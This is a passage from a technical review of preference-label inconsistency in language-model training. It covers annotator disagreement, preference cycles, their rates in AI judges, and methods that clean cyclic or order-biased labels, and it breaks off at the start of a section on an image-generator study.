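The cleanest evidence comes from 44 PRISM conflicts in which the prompt, the answer and the model were the same. The two ratings differed by 35 points on average. One annotator rated the same accurate explanation of whether people can bury a geocache 89 one time and 15 another. Ghafouri and colleagues class 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. They attribute four to faults in the rating process, such as a score of 91 for a reply that only repeated the user's words, and one to a genuine but unsettled view. These classes rest on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could hold a preference about the content, which is largely why all 18 conflicts over greetings, thanks and similar exchanges count as non-attitudes.

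Wording also changed the ratings. Three of the PluriHarms pairs make the same request in different words, and an annotator's two ratings of a pair differed by more than 30 points 16.7 percent of the time. One pair asks how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Annotators rated one version 80 on average and the other 65, and one annotator gave them 100 and 0. Because the averages differed, collecting more ratings of the same two prompts would not remove the difference.

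Ghafouri and colleagues then tested how leaving out the least consistent annotators changes majority labels. This time they measured inconsistency by dividing the spread of an annotator's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the spread in random sets of the same person's ratings. Leaving out annotators with a high ratio flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6 percent of prompts.

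This figure is weaker evidence of error than it first appears, because the measure treats a wide spread within a theme as inconsistency even if the prompts really differ in how harmful they are. The appendix also describes a simulation with panels of five annotators. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels from the more consistent half flipped the labels on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half flipped 11. Changing a small panel therefore flips some labels whichever half the researchers keep.

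Screening out unreliable annotators in advance would be difficult. Age, education, income and political views barely predicted who was inconsistent, and the annotators did not divide into a careful group and a careless one.

These are ratings of similar items, not repeated comparisons. Someone whose ratings drift by 20 points from one day to the next might still choose the same answer whenever they compare the same pair.

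### Disagreement between annotators

Different people also disagree about the same comparison. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual labels behind two public datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compare each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rate each answer for helpfulness, and the difference between a person's two ratings shows which answer they preferred. Annotators favored opposite answers in about 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference.

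Weighted kappa, a standard measure of agreement that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. Results on MT-Bench, a third set of comparisons, are similar. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports unanimous human verdicts for 1,132 of the 1,814 MT-Bench items, or 62 percent.

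We can't tell from rates like these whether annotators made mistakes or wanted different things. If four annotators all preferred the same answer but each picked the other by mistake 12 percent of the time, they would disagree on about 40 percent of pairs, which is close to the MultiPref rate.

Zhang and colleagues read a sample of the disagreements between annotators and found evidence against the labelling-error view. They link more than 75 percent to causes such as the length or complexity of the answers, or prompts that can be read in more than one way. Length was a factor in 38 percent of the MultiPref cases and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 cases. Only 14 and 24 percent, respectively, involved errors, and these were errors in the models' answers, which some annotators may have missed or given less weight. A case can have several causes, and Zhang and colleagues assigned them by reading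 the examples rather than asking the annotators.

Disagreement of this kind can produce a Condorcet cycle, as it does for Ana, Ben and Chloe, but it need not.

### How many cycles errors would produce

Suppose a labeler ranks A above B and B above C, and each label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. The cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A" requires one wrong label and two right ones. The reverse cycle requires two wrong labels and one right one. The chance of a cycle is therefore

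$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon) = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon).$$

An error rate of 10 percent produces cycles in 9 percent of triples, and an error rate of 20 percent produces them in 16 percent. At 50 percent, when every label is a coin flip, 25 percent of triples are cycles.

Most errors do not create cycles. With a 10 percent error rate, 27 percent of triples contain at least one wrong label, but only a third of those are cyclic. The rest form a consistent but wrong ranking. Developers who looked only for cycles would miss most of the mislabelled triples.

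If the same person labels a pair twice, the two labels disagree with probability $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, which is twice the cycle rate given by the formula. Labelers who change their minds on 20 percent of repeated pairs should therefore produce cycles in about 10 percent of triples from error alone. A much higher rate would suggest that some of the cycles reflect real preferences. This is only a rough guide, because errors are more common on close pairs.

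### Cycle rates for AI judges

Researchers have measured cycles mostly in AI judges, which can cheaply compare every pair in a set of answers. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested three models as judges of answers to questions that need several sentences of explanation. They ran each comparison three times and took the majority verdict. GPT-4o's verdicts violated transitivity 4.7 percent of the time, Llama-4's 12.2 percent and Gemini-2.5's 15.3 percent. By the formula, independent errors on about 5, 14 and 19 percent of pairs would be enough to produce these rates.

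All three judges agreed with human preference labels between 68 and 69 percent of the time, even though one had three times as many cycles as another.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) compared answers from three models at a time on the 805 AlpacaEval instructions. They asked an LLM judge about each pair in both orders, twice per order, and averaged the probabilities. They counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, preferences were non-transitive on 4.0 percent of instructions when the three models differed widely in quality and on 8.5 percent when all three were close. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 20.9 and 22.9 percent.

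Many of these violations came from the measurement. With GPT-4-Turbo, averaging over both orders produced 17 to 44 percent fewer violations than showing each pair in a random order. The answers were the same either way, so their quality cannot explain the difference. In the closest set of three models, the judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs on 217 instructions. One of those instructions showed a violation, compared with 67 of the other 588. However, close answers may cause both the violations and the judge's switching of winners between orders, so this contrast alone does not show that order effects create cycles.

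Xu and colleagues also compared 20 models by their average win rates over all the instructions and found no cycle. When they replaced the averages over both orders with single verdicts in random order, a cycle appeared: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. The error view predicts this, since noisier measurement should produce more cycles.

The lowest rates of cycles come from *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026). Four AI judges compared summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. Each article had four summaries of nearly equal length, which makes four triples per article and 800 in all. The researchers called a triple decided if, for all three pairs, the judge picked the same winner regardless of which summary came first. They tested each judge with the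 article placed before the summaries and after them, which gives eight settings. At most 1.7 percent of decided triples were cyclic in any setting, and four settings had no cycles.

| Study | How a pair gets its verdict | Which triples count | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jahan and colleagues | Majority of three calls | Testable triples | 4.7–15.3% |
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | Average over both orders, with a tie zone | All, including those with ties | 4.0–8.5% |
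| Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | Average over both orders, no tie zone | All | 0.25–2.9% |
| Zarei and colleagues | Same winner in both orders | Decided triples only | 0–1.7% |

### Why the rates are not comparable

Ties make the largest difference. Xu and colleagues count several patterns with ties as violations, including one in which A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C. Consistent scores can produce this pattern. If A, B and C have Bradley–Terry scores of 0.16, 0.08 and 0, then A beats B 52 percent of the time, B beats C equally often, and A beats C 54 percent of the time. The first two results are close enough to even to count as ties, but the third is not.

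Without the tie zone, GPT-4-Turbo's highest rate falls from 8.5 to 2.9 percent. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rates fall further, to between 0.25 and 2.0 percent. Yet on more than 96 percent of instructions, its choice for at least one pair depended on the order in which the responses were shown. Xu and colleagues suggest that fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, still determine its averaged verdicts and make the resulting rankings consistent. A judge with consistent biases can therefore have a low cycle rate even when its verdicts are wrong.

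The number of ties also depends on how researchers combine the judgments from the two orders. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, choose between the first answer, the second answer and a tie. Its accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7 percent when they combined its top choices from the two orders, and 73.1 percent when they averaged the probabilities before taking the top choice. With the first method, many pairs became ties because the two top choices contradicted each other, even though the model was more confident in one order than in the other.

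Leaving out pairs whose winner changes with the order of presentation lowers the cycle rate, because it removes the least certain verdicts. If a judge errs independently on 20 percent of its verdicts, its single verdicts form cycles in 16 percent of triples, but among triples where both orders agree on every pair, only 5.5 percent are cyclic. The exclusion also leaves fewer triples to count. Zarei and colleagues had only 117 to 365 decided triples out of 800, depending on the judge and the layout, and they note that zero cycles in 117 triples still allows a true rate near 2.5 percent.

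Jahan and colleagues exclude a different group, the triples in which B beats both A and C. They call these untestable because no result between A and C could complete a cycle. Excluding these transitive triples raises the cycle rate. If the judge is accurate and the letters are assigned at random, B is the best answer in a third of triples, so excluding them would raise a rate of 2 percent to 3 percent.

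When researchers count prompts that contain a cycle instead of cyclic triples, the rate depends on the number of answers per prompt. Three answers form one triple, four answers form four triples, and ten answers form 120. If 2 percent of triples are cyclic, as many as 8 percent of prompts with four answers could contain a cycle. The figure from Chen and colleagues' HelpSteer simulation is a rate per set of four answers, not per triple.

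The rate of violations also depends on how close the answers are in quality. GPT-4-Turbo produced roughly twice as many violations on a set of closely matched models as on a set that differed widely. Developers who sample several answers from the same model are likely to get answers of similar quality, so a benchmark that compares strong models with weak ones may understate the rate of violations in their data.

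Many datasets cannot reveal cycles. Jahan and colleagues collected 1.3 million human labels, but more than nine tenths come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. The source dataset treats a comment as preferred to an earlier one if it has a higher score. Scores rank the comments, so the labels cannot form a cycle, even if readers comparing each pair directly would have produced one.

### Separating errors from real cycles

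The most direct test is to have a labeler judge every pair in a triple several times. If a labeler with a settled ranking errs 20 percent of the time, single labels form cycles in 16 percent of triples, majorities of three labels in 9 percent, and majorities of five in 5.5 percent. A real cycle would persist as more labels were added. The test requires 15 judgments per triple for five labels on each pair, and it works only if the labeler doesn't simply remember earlier choices. Even a persistent cycle might come from a ranking that changes between occasions, as Regenwetter and colleagues argued.

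Repeating the question works less well for AI judges. Jahan and colleagues set their judges to give the most likely answer each time, so three calls often repeat the same mistake. Reversing the order or rewording the question changes more of the possible causes of the error.

Researchers can also hold the criterion constant. If a labeler chose A over B for accuracy and C over A for brevity, asking only about accuracy should remove the cycle. A cycle that remains could be an error or a real preference about that one quality. Xu and colleagues tried this by giving GPT-4-Turbo a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each instruction. In the closest set of models, the checklists reduced violations only from 68 to 64, and without the tie zone there were 23 violations with or without them. Xu and colleagues suggest that the checklists may have been too coarse to separate similar answers, but the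 result gives little support to the idea that shifting criteria caused most of the cycles.

Asking the judge to write out its reasoning before choosing raised the number of instructions with the same winners in both orders from 217 to 301, but it also raised the number of violations from 68 to 153. Ties may again explain part of the increase in violations. Wang and colleagues found that written reasoning makes a judge's probabilities more extreme. If the judge is nearly certain of a different winner in each order, the average is close to one half and counts as a tie. Without the tie zone, violations still rose from 23 to 47, so weaker order effects do not always mean fewer cycles.

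A third test compares the cycle count with what random errors would produce. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, the judge with the highest cycle rate was OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120b. With the article first, swapping the order of a pair changed its winner 25 percent of the time. Independent errors on about 15 percent of verdicts would cause that many changes. They would also produce cycles in about 2.8 percent of decided triples, or 10 of the 352, compared with the six actually found. Random error is therefore enough to explain these cycles, although a few could still be real.

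The closest equivalent for human labels is Xing's analysis of Chatbot Arena votes, which found slightly more cyclic variation than sampling noise would produce, but it compared whole models. Human comparisons of individual answers rarely allow any of these tests. MultiPref has four labels on each pair, but only two answers in each example, too few to form a cycle. HelpSteer2's preferences come from ratings, so a single annotator's preferences cannot form one. PRISM repeats some items, but these are also ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the more widely used datasets, the same person seldom judges the same output twice. The share of human cycles that would remain after careful relabeling is therefore unknown.

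A modest first step would be to measure the error rate. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. For comparison labels, researchers could use the share of repeats that got a different label to estimate how many cycles error alone would produce. To find out whether there are more cycles than that, they would still need the same people to label every pair among at least three answers.

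### How Skywork-Reward-V2 corrects labels

Some developers correct suspicious labels without establishing why they conflict. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this with 40 million preference pairs, most of them from public datasets. The system combines careful human labels with AI judges and score-based reward models.

The first stage covers about a million pairs. For each pair, a language model records the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what users would want from an answer, and a guideline for choosing. Human annotators check a small part of the data using this information. They must use a search engine to check facts and have code run to see whether it works. The annotators make the final decisions, which become the "gold" labels.

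The developers then train a reward model on labels from AI judges and test it against the gold labels. For each gold-labeled pair the model gets wrong, they retrieve eight similar pairs from the unchecked data. They retrieve fewer for pairs it gets right, depending on its confidence, with four at 60 percent and one at 90 percent. Several AI judges label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labeled examples in the prompt and the two answers in random order. Each judge gives several verdicts, which the developers combine for that judge and then across judges. They repeat the whole process eight times.

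The second stage handles the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work. One filter keeps a label if the best reward model from the first stage gives the recorded winner a better than even chance. Otherwise, the AI judges decide. A second filter keeps a pair if the label agrees with another reward model, trained only on human-checked labels, and with either the AI judges or the first reward model.

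The two stages kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million. Adding discarded pairs back with the winner and loser reversed improved the reward model's benchmark scores.

This system would catch every cycle, even though it does not search for them. A reward model that scores answers one at a time cannot fit all three labels in a cycle, so the first filter must send at least one of them to the AI judges, whether that label came from a misclick or a real preference.

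The filter is also less likely to catch errors that the reward model shares. If annotators consistently favored long answers and the reward model learned to do the same, its scores would match their labels, and the filter would pass them without further review. The human-checked labels guard against this only where annotators noticed the bias.

Correction is easiest to justify when a search or a test run can show which answer is right, and harder to justify for the disagreements over length and style that Zhang and colleagues found. Suppose the data contain the majority labels of Ana, Ben and Chloe, and the reward model ranks A first, B second and C third. The filter flags the label that puts C above A. If the AI judges agree with the reward model and the developers reverse the label, the cycle disappears, but two of the three people still prefer C to A.

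## Experiments that train on inconsistent and cleaned labels

If a model inherits contradictions from its labels, it should contradict itself less when trained on cleaned labels than when trained on the original ones. Researchers have tested this on pairwise judges, which learn verdicts directly and can therefore reproduce a preference cycle. The experiments on policies are less direct, and most measure only answer quality.

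### ELSPR

In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to imitate a large one, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max. They took prompts from the five parts of AlpacaEval, along with answers from 21 language models. The large judge compared each pair of answers from 14 of these models in both orders, and its verdicts became the small judge's training labels. The researchers kept the other seven models' answers for testing. Fourteen answers make 91 pairs per prompt, so these labels can contain many cycles, unlike most preference data.

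The researchers drew the verdicts on each prompt as a network, with an arrow from the loser of each pair to the winner. If the winner changed when the two answers swapped places, they treated the pair as a tie and drew arrows in both directions. Three or more answers form a non-transitive group if the arrows lead from any one of them to any other, unless every pair in the group is a tie. The researchers measured inconsistency as the share of answers that belong to such a group.

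This measure gives much higher numbers than a count of cyclic triples. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers consistently, except that its verdict on the best and the worst depends on which is shown first. That pair becomes a tie. The arrows lead up from the worst answer through the others to the best, and the tie leads back down, so all seven answers count as non-transitive and the rate for this prompt rises from 0 to 100 percent. A tie between two neighbors in the ranking would have left the rate at zero.

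To clean the labels, the researchers counted the arrows pointing at each answer as its wins, with a tie counting as a win for both answers. Within each group of answers connected in this way, they replaced the verdicts with a ranking by number of wins. They then kept only the teacher's original labels that agreed with the new network, about 80 percent of the total.

For each of the five parts of AlpacaEval, Yu and colleagues trained one student on the raw labels and one on the cleaned labels, then tested all ten students on all five parts. They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the student. The table gives the average percentage of answers in non-transitive groups. The teacher's rate was 68.0%.

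| Labels used to train the student | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 70.3 |
| Raw | 64.3 | 60.6 |
| Cleaned | 50.5 | 48.1 |

Training on the raw labels, which contained all of the teacher's contradictions, made both students more consistent than before. The Qwen student ended up close to the teacher's level. It inherited inconsistency relative to a copy trained on cleaned labels, whose inconsistency rate was 14 points lower, but not relative to its own starting point. The cleaned labels gave the lower rate in all 50 combinations of student model, training set and test set.

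The smaller amount of data does not explain the difference. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen students on the raw labels with a random fifth removed. On prompts from the same part of AlpacaEval as the training data, the average rates were 59.9 percent for raw labels, 60.1 for randomly reduced labels and 46.7 for cleaned labels. The effect also held on new prompts from a different part, where the Qwen students averaged 65.4 percent with raw labels and 51.5 with cleaned ones.

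It is less clear that removing cycles caused the improvement. If the teacher picked whichever answer came first, its two labels for that pair contradict each other, and at most one can survive the cleaning. The cleaned data therefore contain fewer order effects as well as fewer cycles. The measure treats order effects as ties, which help to create non-transitive groups, so a student with weaker position bias would score better even with the same number of true cycles. Training a student on labels with only the order conflicts removed would help to separate the two explanations, but the experiment did not include this.

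The gap between raw and cleaned labels was smaller in a version of the experiment that let the judges declare ties themselves. On prompts from their own part of AlpacaEval, the Qwen students had an average non-transitivity rate of 78.5 percent with raw labels and 75.1 percent with cleaned ones, a gap of 3 points instead of 13. On the Vicuna part, the rate was higher with cleaned labels, at 85.9 percent against 83.2. Yu and colleagues explain that the student trained on raw labels declared more ties there, and groups made up entirely of ties don't count as non-transitive.

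Cleaning the labels made the Qwen students' verdicts contradict each other much less often, but it barely changed how often the students agreed with people. Their average agreement with the majority of human annotators rose from 66.5 to 67.1 percent, while the teacher's was 68.9 percent. The annotators agreed with each other only about 66 percent of the time, which leaves little room for improvement.

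### REPAIR

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, had already run a similar test with human labels and artificial errors. They used 14,800 comparisons between summaries, about six for each text. They measured transitivity as the share of randomly drawn groups of five summaries that had no cycle. If a judge flipped a coin for every pair, only 12 percent of groups would have no cycle.

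The original labels scored 98.4 percent. That figure somewhat overstates the annotators' consistency, because five summaries make ten pairs and most texts had fewer than ten comparisons. Randomly flipping 10 percent of the labels lowered the score to 87.6 percent.

REPAIR, the method for correcting the flipped labels, gives each summary a score equal to its wins minus its losses, divided by its number of comparisons. It ranks the summaries by this score and writes out the comparisons that the ranking implies. This produced 30,900 labels with no cycles. Some of them may still be wrong, because the method has no information about which labels were flipped.

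The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the flipped labels and, separately, on the repaired ones. They tested the judges on 200 examples, with the following results in percent.

| Training labels | Groups of five without a cycle | Same winner in both orders | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 70.2 | 64.3 |
| 10 percent flipped | 91.9 | 88.4 | 70.3 |
| Repaired | 95.4 | 91.2 | 70.1 |

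The results resemble ELSPR's. Training on labels with errors made the judge more consistent, and training on repaired labels made it even more consistent but did not increase its agreement with people. The judge trained on flipped labels had cycles in 8.1 percent of groups, compared with 12.4 percent in the labels, even though it gave a verdict on every pair, which creates more opportunities for cycles. Random flips have no pattern that a model can apply to new summaries, so they are the kind of error most likely to average out.

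The second step is hard to interpret because the repaired set contained about twice as many labels as the flipped set. The extra training could account for some or all of the improvement from 91.9 to 95.4 percent. The comparison did not include a judge trained on a repaired set cut down to 14,800 labels, or one trained on the original labels before the flips.

Becoming more consistent about which of two summaries is better did not help a judge answer consistently when asked which is worse. If a judge prefers A when asked which is better, it should choose B when asked which is worse. The untrained model did so 63.8 percent of the time, and the judges trained on flipped and repaired labels did so about 61 percent. The rate rose to 87.9 percent only when the researchers added labels for the reversed question.

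### DPO on a model's own verdicts

ELSPR and REPAIR both used supervised training to teach a judge model to reproduce the recorded verdict on a pair of answers. Neither trained a policy with RLHF or DPO. A policy's implicit scores cannot form a cycle, so an experiment on a policy has to examine either its verdicts when asked to compare answers or the quality of what it writes.

Zhang, Yin and Wan (2024) examined both inconsistent and cleaned labels in *ContraSolver*. They had Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B write several answers to each prompt and compare them, then used DPO to train each model on some of its own judgments.

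The method first connects all the answers through the model's most confident verdicts, without closing any loop. If one of the remaining verdicts would complete a cycle, the method marks it as a contradiction and adds the other verdicts in that cycle to the DPO data. For example, if the model is confident that A beats B and B beats C, but only slightly prefers C to A, the first two verdicts become training pairs and the third is left out. The method assumes that confident verdicts are more reliable, which the researchers acknowledge no one has scientifically validated.

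In all eight combinations of model and task, fewer prompts produced contradictory verdicts after training. For Vicuna, the share fell from 30.6 to 18.9 percent on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The share fell least for Llama on movie reviews, from 22.1 to 19.7 percent.

The experiment does not show that leaving out contradictory verdicts caused the models to contradict themselves less. Any DPO training on a model's own verdicts might have had the same effect. The researchers compared the trained models only with the untrained ones, and measured contradictions on the same prompts and answers that had supplied the training data. They also trained models on randomly chosen verdicts and on the most confident verdicts, but reported only the quality of those models' answers.

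The quality results do include these alternatives. On one safety test, Llama gave safe answers 68.4 percent of the time when trained with the cycle-based selection, 63.0 percent with the most confident verdicts and 56.2 percent with random ones. On another safety test, the three Vicuna models scored within 0.6 points of each other.

*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) also compares DPO on a judge's stated verdicts with DPO on labels from a probe, a small classifier applied to the same judge's internal activity. The probe produced better training labels, but the paper measures accuracy and not whether the trained policy contradicted itself.

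### Removing cycles during reinforcement learning

In *Taming the Judge*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed cycles from an AI judge's verdicts while training a policy on them. For each prompt, the policy writes several answers and the judge, Qwen3-32B, compares every pair. The standard approach rewards each answer by its share of wins. The new method deletes the fewest verdicts needed to remove all cycles, then rewards each answer by its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. In both cases, the training algorithm rescales the rewards within each group of answers and makes the higher-reward answers more likely.

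For example, suppose five answers rank A, B, C, D, E from best to worst, and the judge gets every pair right except that it prefers E to A. By share of wins, A ties with B and D ties with E. Every cycle includes the preference for E over A, so the method deletes it. The rewards become 3, 2, 0, −2 and −3, which restores the correct order.

When three answers form a cycle on their own, nothing shows which verdict is wrong. Deleting any one of the three verdicts breaks the cycle, so the choice is arbitrary. For Ana, Ben and Chloe's preferences, the share of wins would correctly give all three answers the same reward, but deleting a verdict would put one of them first.

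If a prompt has no cycle and a tie counts as half a win, the two methods give identical rewards after rescaling. Any real difference between the trained policies must therefore come from prompts with cycles. When Qwen3-32B compared sets of four answers from RewardBench 2, between 2.3 and 6.7 percent of prompts had a cycle, depending on the wording of the model's instructions.

The gains in quality were small. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult coding, math and writing requests, Qwen3-14B scored 49.0 before training, 51.4 after training with rewards based on share of wins, and 52.7 after training with the cycles removed. The smaller Qwen3-8B, trained with a different algorithm, scored 51.8 with rewards based on share of wins and 52.3 with the cycles removed. On a separate writing benchmark, Qwen3-8B did slightly better with the cycles left in.

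The researchers also compared ways of breaking cycles, using different instructions for the judge:

| Treatment of cycles | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Left in | 51.2 |
| Broken at random | 51.6 |
| Conflicting verdicts reversed | 51.0 |
| Smallest set of verdicts deleted | 52.7 |

In *Taming the Judge*, reversing verdicts did worse than leaving the cycles alone, although it had helped Liu and colleagues in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. *Skywork-Reward-V2* chose the pairs to reverse with the help of human-checked labels, whereas *Taming the Judge* relied only on the pattern of the judge's own verdicts, which is a weaker guide to which verdicts are wrong.

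Each reported score is the highest that either of two training runs reached at any point. Picking the maximum of many noisy scores tends to overstate performance, and two runs give little idea of how much the results vary by chance. Removing cycles also added the same 0.6 points with the instructions that produced the most cycles as with those that produced the fewest, so the benefit did not grow with the number of cycles. Still, the method came out ahead with all three judges that the researchers tried, by an average of 1.3 points.

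In the same tests, the judge was most accurate, at 85.7 percent, with the instructions that produced the most cycles, and least accurate, at 76.8 percent, with those that produced the fewest. Ties could explain this pattern, because a tie counts as a wrong verdict in the accuracy test but can never be part of a cycle. Choosing a judge by its cycle rate alone would have selected the least accurate version.

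These results all concern the quality of the policies' answers. The researchers did not ask the trained policies to compare answers, so the experiment does not show whether their verdicts would have contained cycles like the judge's.

### Removing cycles before instruction tuning

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, removed cycles from preference judgments before choosing which answers a model should imitate, because the judgments often contradicted each other. When GPT-4o compared ten answers from the same model, its judgments contained a cycle for 64 percent of coding problems and 38 percent of math problems.

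The method adds up the verdicts of three small judges, so that opposing verdicts on a pair cancel, and deletes the weakest combined verdicts needed to break every cycle. An exact solution would take too long for large sets of answers, so the method uses an approximation. It then ranks each answer by how many others it beats, directly or through a chain of verdicts.

The training experiment started with 5,000 prompts with eight answers each and used only the top-ranked answer to each prompt. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B learned to imitate those answers. Neither model trained on the comparison labels themselves, so a contradiction among the judges could affect the models only by changing which answer they imitated.

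Llama-2's average score from a reward model was 65.1 before training, 66.1 after training on randomly chosen answers, 66.7 with the longest answers and 67.2 with the answers the method selected. The method also beat choosing the longest answers by about half a point for Mistral. These scores measure only quality. The experiment also had no model trained on the three judges' combined verdicts with the cycles left in, so the gain may have come from using several judges.

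Hu and colleagues did make that comparison in a test without training. They used the judges to pick the best of ten answers from Qwen2-72B on five benchmarks. The average score was 54.9 with the cycles left in and 56.1 with them removed. Removing cycles from a single judge's verdicts also helped, by 0.9 to 2.0 points.

*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) reports less benefit from the same kind of repair. Four AI judges compared summaries from eight systems for each of 30 articles. Depending on the judge, between 33 and 50 percent of articles had at least one cyclic triple, but the cycles were concentrated in a few articles. For the worst article, one judge's verdicts were cyclic in 30.4 percent of triples, more than the 25 percent expected from coin flips. With only one of the four judges, deleting the smallest set of conflicting verdicts produced better rankings than counting wins.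 The paper recommends using cycles to find the inputs on which a judge is unreliable, rather than to correct the judge's overall ranking.

### Opposing labels in DPO

Labels can also contradict each other on a single pair of answers, when two people prefer different ones. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, studied what DPO does with such labels. They had GPT-3.5 write answers expressing different opinions on survey questions about global issues, such as whether the availability of foreign products is good for the country. The preferred answers in the training data followed the distribution of opinions in the United States, Pakistan or South Africa, and the researchers drew the rejected ones at random.

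DPO fits a single score gap to all the labels on a pair, so the gap favors the answer the majority preferred. When $\beta$ is small, even a modest gap can shift almost all of the policy's answers to the majority's choice.

The researchers observed this direction of change in two small models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B. During training, the score gap between preferred and rejected answers grew for majority opinions, but for minority opinions it stayed negative and kept falling. The policy's distribution of opinions also moved further from the survey's. Successfully fitting one score to opposing labels would produce these results, although Yao and colleagues describe them as DPO struggling to optimize minority preferences.

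The alternative method trains the model to state an opinion first and then write an answer that supports it. Each label now marks which answer better fits a given opinion, so labels from people who disagree no longer conflict. This method brought the distribution of the policy's stated opinions closer to the survey's.

The experiment measures how well a policy represents a group's opinions. It does not test for cycles or for contradictions in the policy's own verdicts. But it shows one way inconsistent labels can cause a different fault, since training on labels from people who disagreed with each other produced a policy that mostly expressed the majority's view.

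### The "trickle-down" study

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, traced how a fault in a reward model affected a policy, but they used "consistency" in a different sense. They call a reward model consistent if it matches similar prompts to the right answers. For example, one prompt asks for the primary colors in subtractive color models, and another asks for those in additive models. A consistent reward model should score "cyan, magenta, and yellow" above "red, green, and blue" for the first prompt. It should also score "cyan, magenta, and yellow" higher for the first prompt than for the second.

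A reward model can fail this test even if its scores don't contradict one another, or even if its training labels were perfectly consistent. The models that Shen and colleagues trained from LLaMA-7B performed close to chance, choosing the right answer 53.6 percent of the time and the right prompt 49.4 percent of the time, compared with 82.8 and 81.7 percent for people.

Further training on examples of this kind raised the two figures to 64.2 and 62.9 percent. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons, the usual test of a reward model, rose only from 75.6 to 76.6 percent, so it would not have shown most of the change.

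The researchers then used RLHF to train one policy with the standard reward model and another with the improved one, on questions from the Stack Exchange websites. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, the policy trained with the improved reward model scored 3.89 on single questions and 3.18 on longer conversations, compared with 3.44 and 2.39 for the other policy. People who rated answers to 500 Stack Exchange questions also gave it a higher average for usefulness, 57.8 percent against 50.9. Relevance and factual accuracy hardly differed between the two.

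Shen and colleagues measured the consistency of the reward models but only the quality of the policies. They also improved the reward model by adding a new kind of training example, and did not remove contradictory labels from the existing examples. Their results are evidence that a reward model's faults affect the policy trained with it, but not that cycles in comparison labels affect the policy.

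## Whether order effects in labels reach the trained model

The cleaning step in ELSPR removed both cycles and contradictions between the two orders of a pair, so the experiment could not show which of them the student models had learned. Whether order effects reach a trained model depends on whether its input includes the order of the two responses, which is true of a pairwise judge but not of a score-based reward model or a DPO-trained policy.

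### When the model never sees the order

Suppose labelers truly prefer answer A to answer B 45 percent of the time, and whichever answer comes first gains 10 percentage points. A then wins 55 percent of comparisons when it comes first and 35 percent when it comes second. If A always comes first, its fitted score is 0.20 above B's. If each answer comes first half the time, A wins 45 percent overall and its score is 0.20 below B's, which matches the true preference. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A over B by about 7.4 in the first case and divides them by 7.4 in the second. The fitted scores reverse the true order only if A comes first in more than three quarters of the comparisons.

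Balancing the orders restores exactly 45 percent here because the bonus adds and subtracts the same number of percentage points. If the order effect shifts the log odds instead, balancing keeps the ranking but shrinks the fitted gap between the answers. Suppose labelers would prefer an answer 80 percent of the time without an order effect, and that appearing first adds 1 to its log odds while appearing second subtracts 1. The answer then wins 92 percent of comparisons when it appears first and 60 percent when it appears second, which averages to 76 percent. The fitted gap falls from 1.39 to 1.13, much as it would if random mistakes had flipped some of the labels.

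Order effects are more serious when position correlates with content. Suppose a developer compares answers from a new model and an old one, and always puts the new model's answer first. The reward model isn't given the position, but it can detect the new model's style, such as longer paragraphs or more lists. It therefore learns to attribute the 10-point bonus to that style, and any policy trained against it learns a consistent bias toward the style.

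*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* argues that position bias matters less in training than in benchmarking, because both answers in a training comparison come from the same model. That removes the most obvious link between position and content, but a developer could create another by always placing the model's most likely answer before a random sample.

### An image generator trained on a judge with position bias

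The most direct test on a trained policy comes from image generation. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained the generator SD3.5-Medium by reinforcement learning. The generator produced eight images for each prompt, the AI judge Qwen3-VL-8B assessed them, and training made the better-rated images more likely. The researchers kept the same judge and changed only how they asked it to assess the images.

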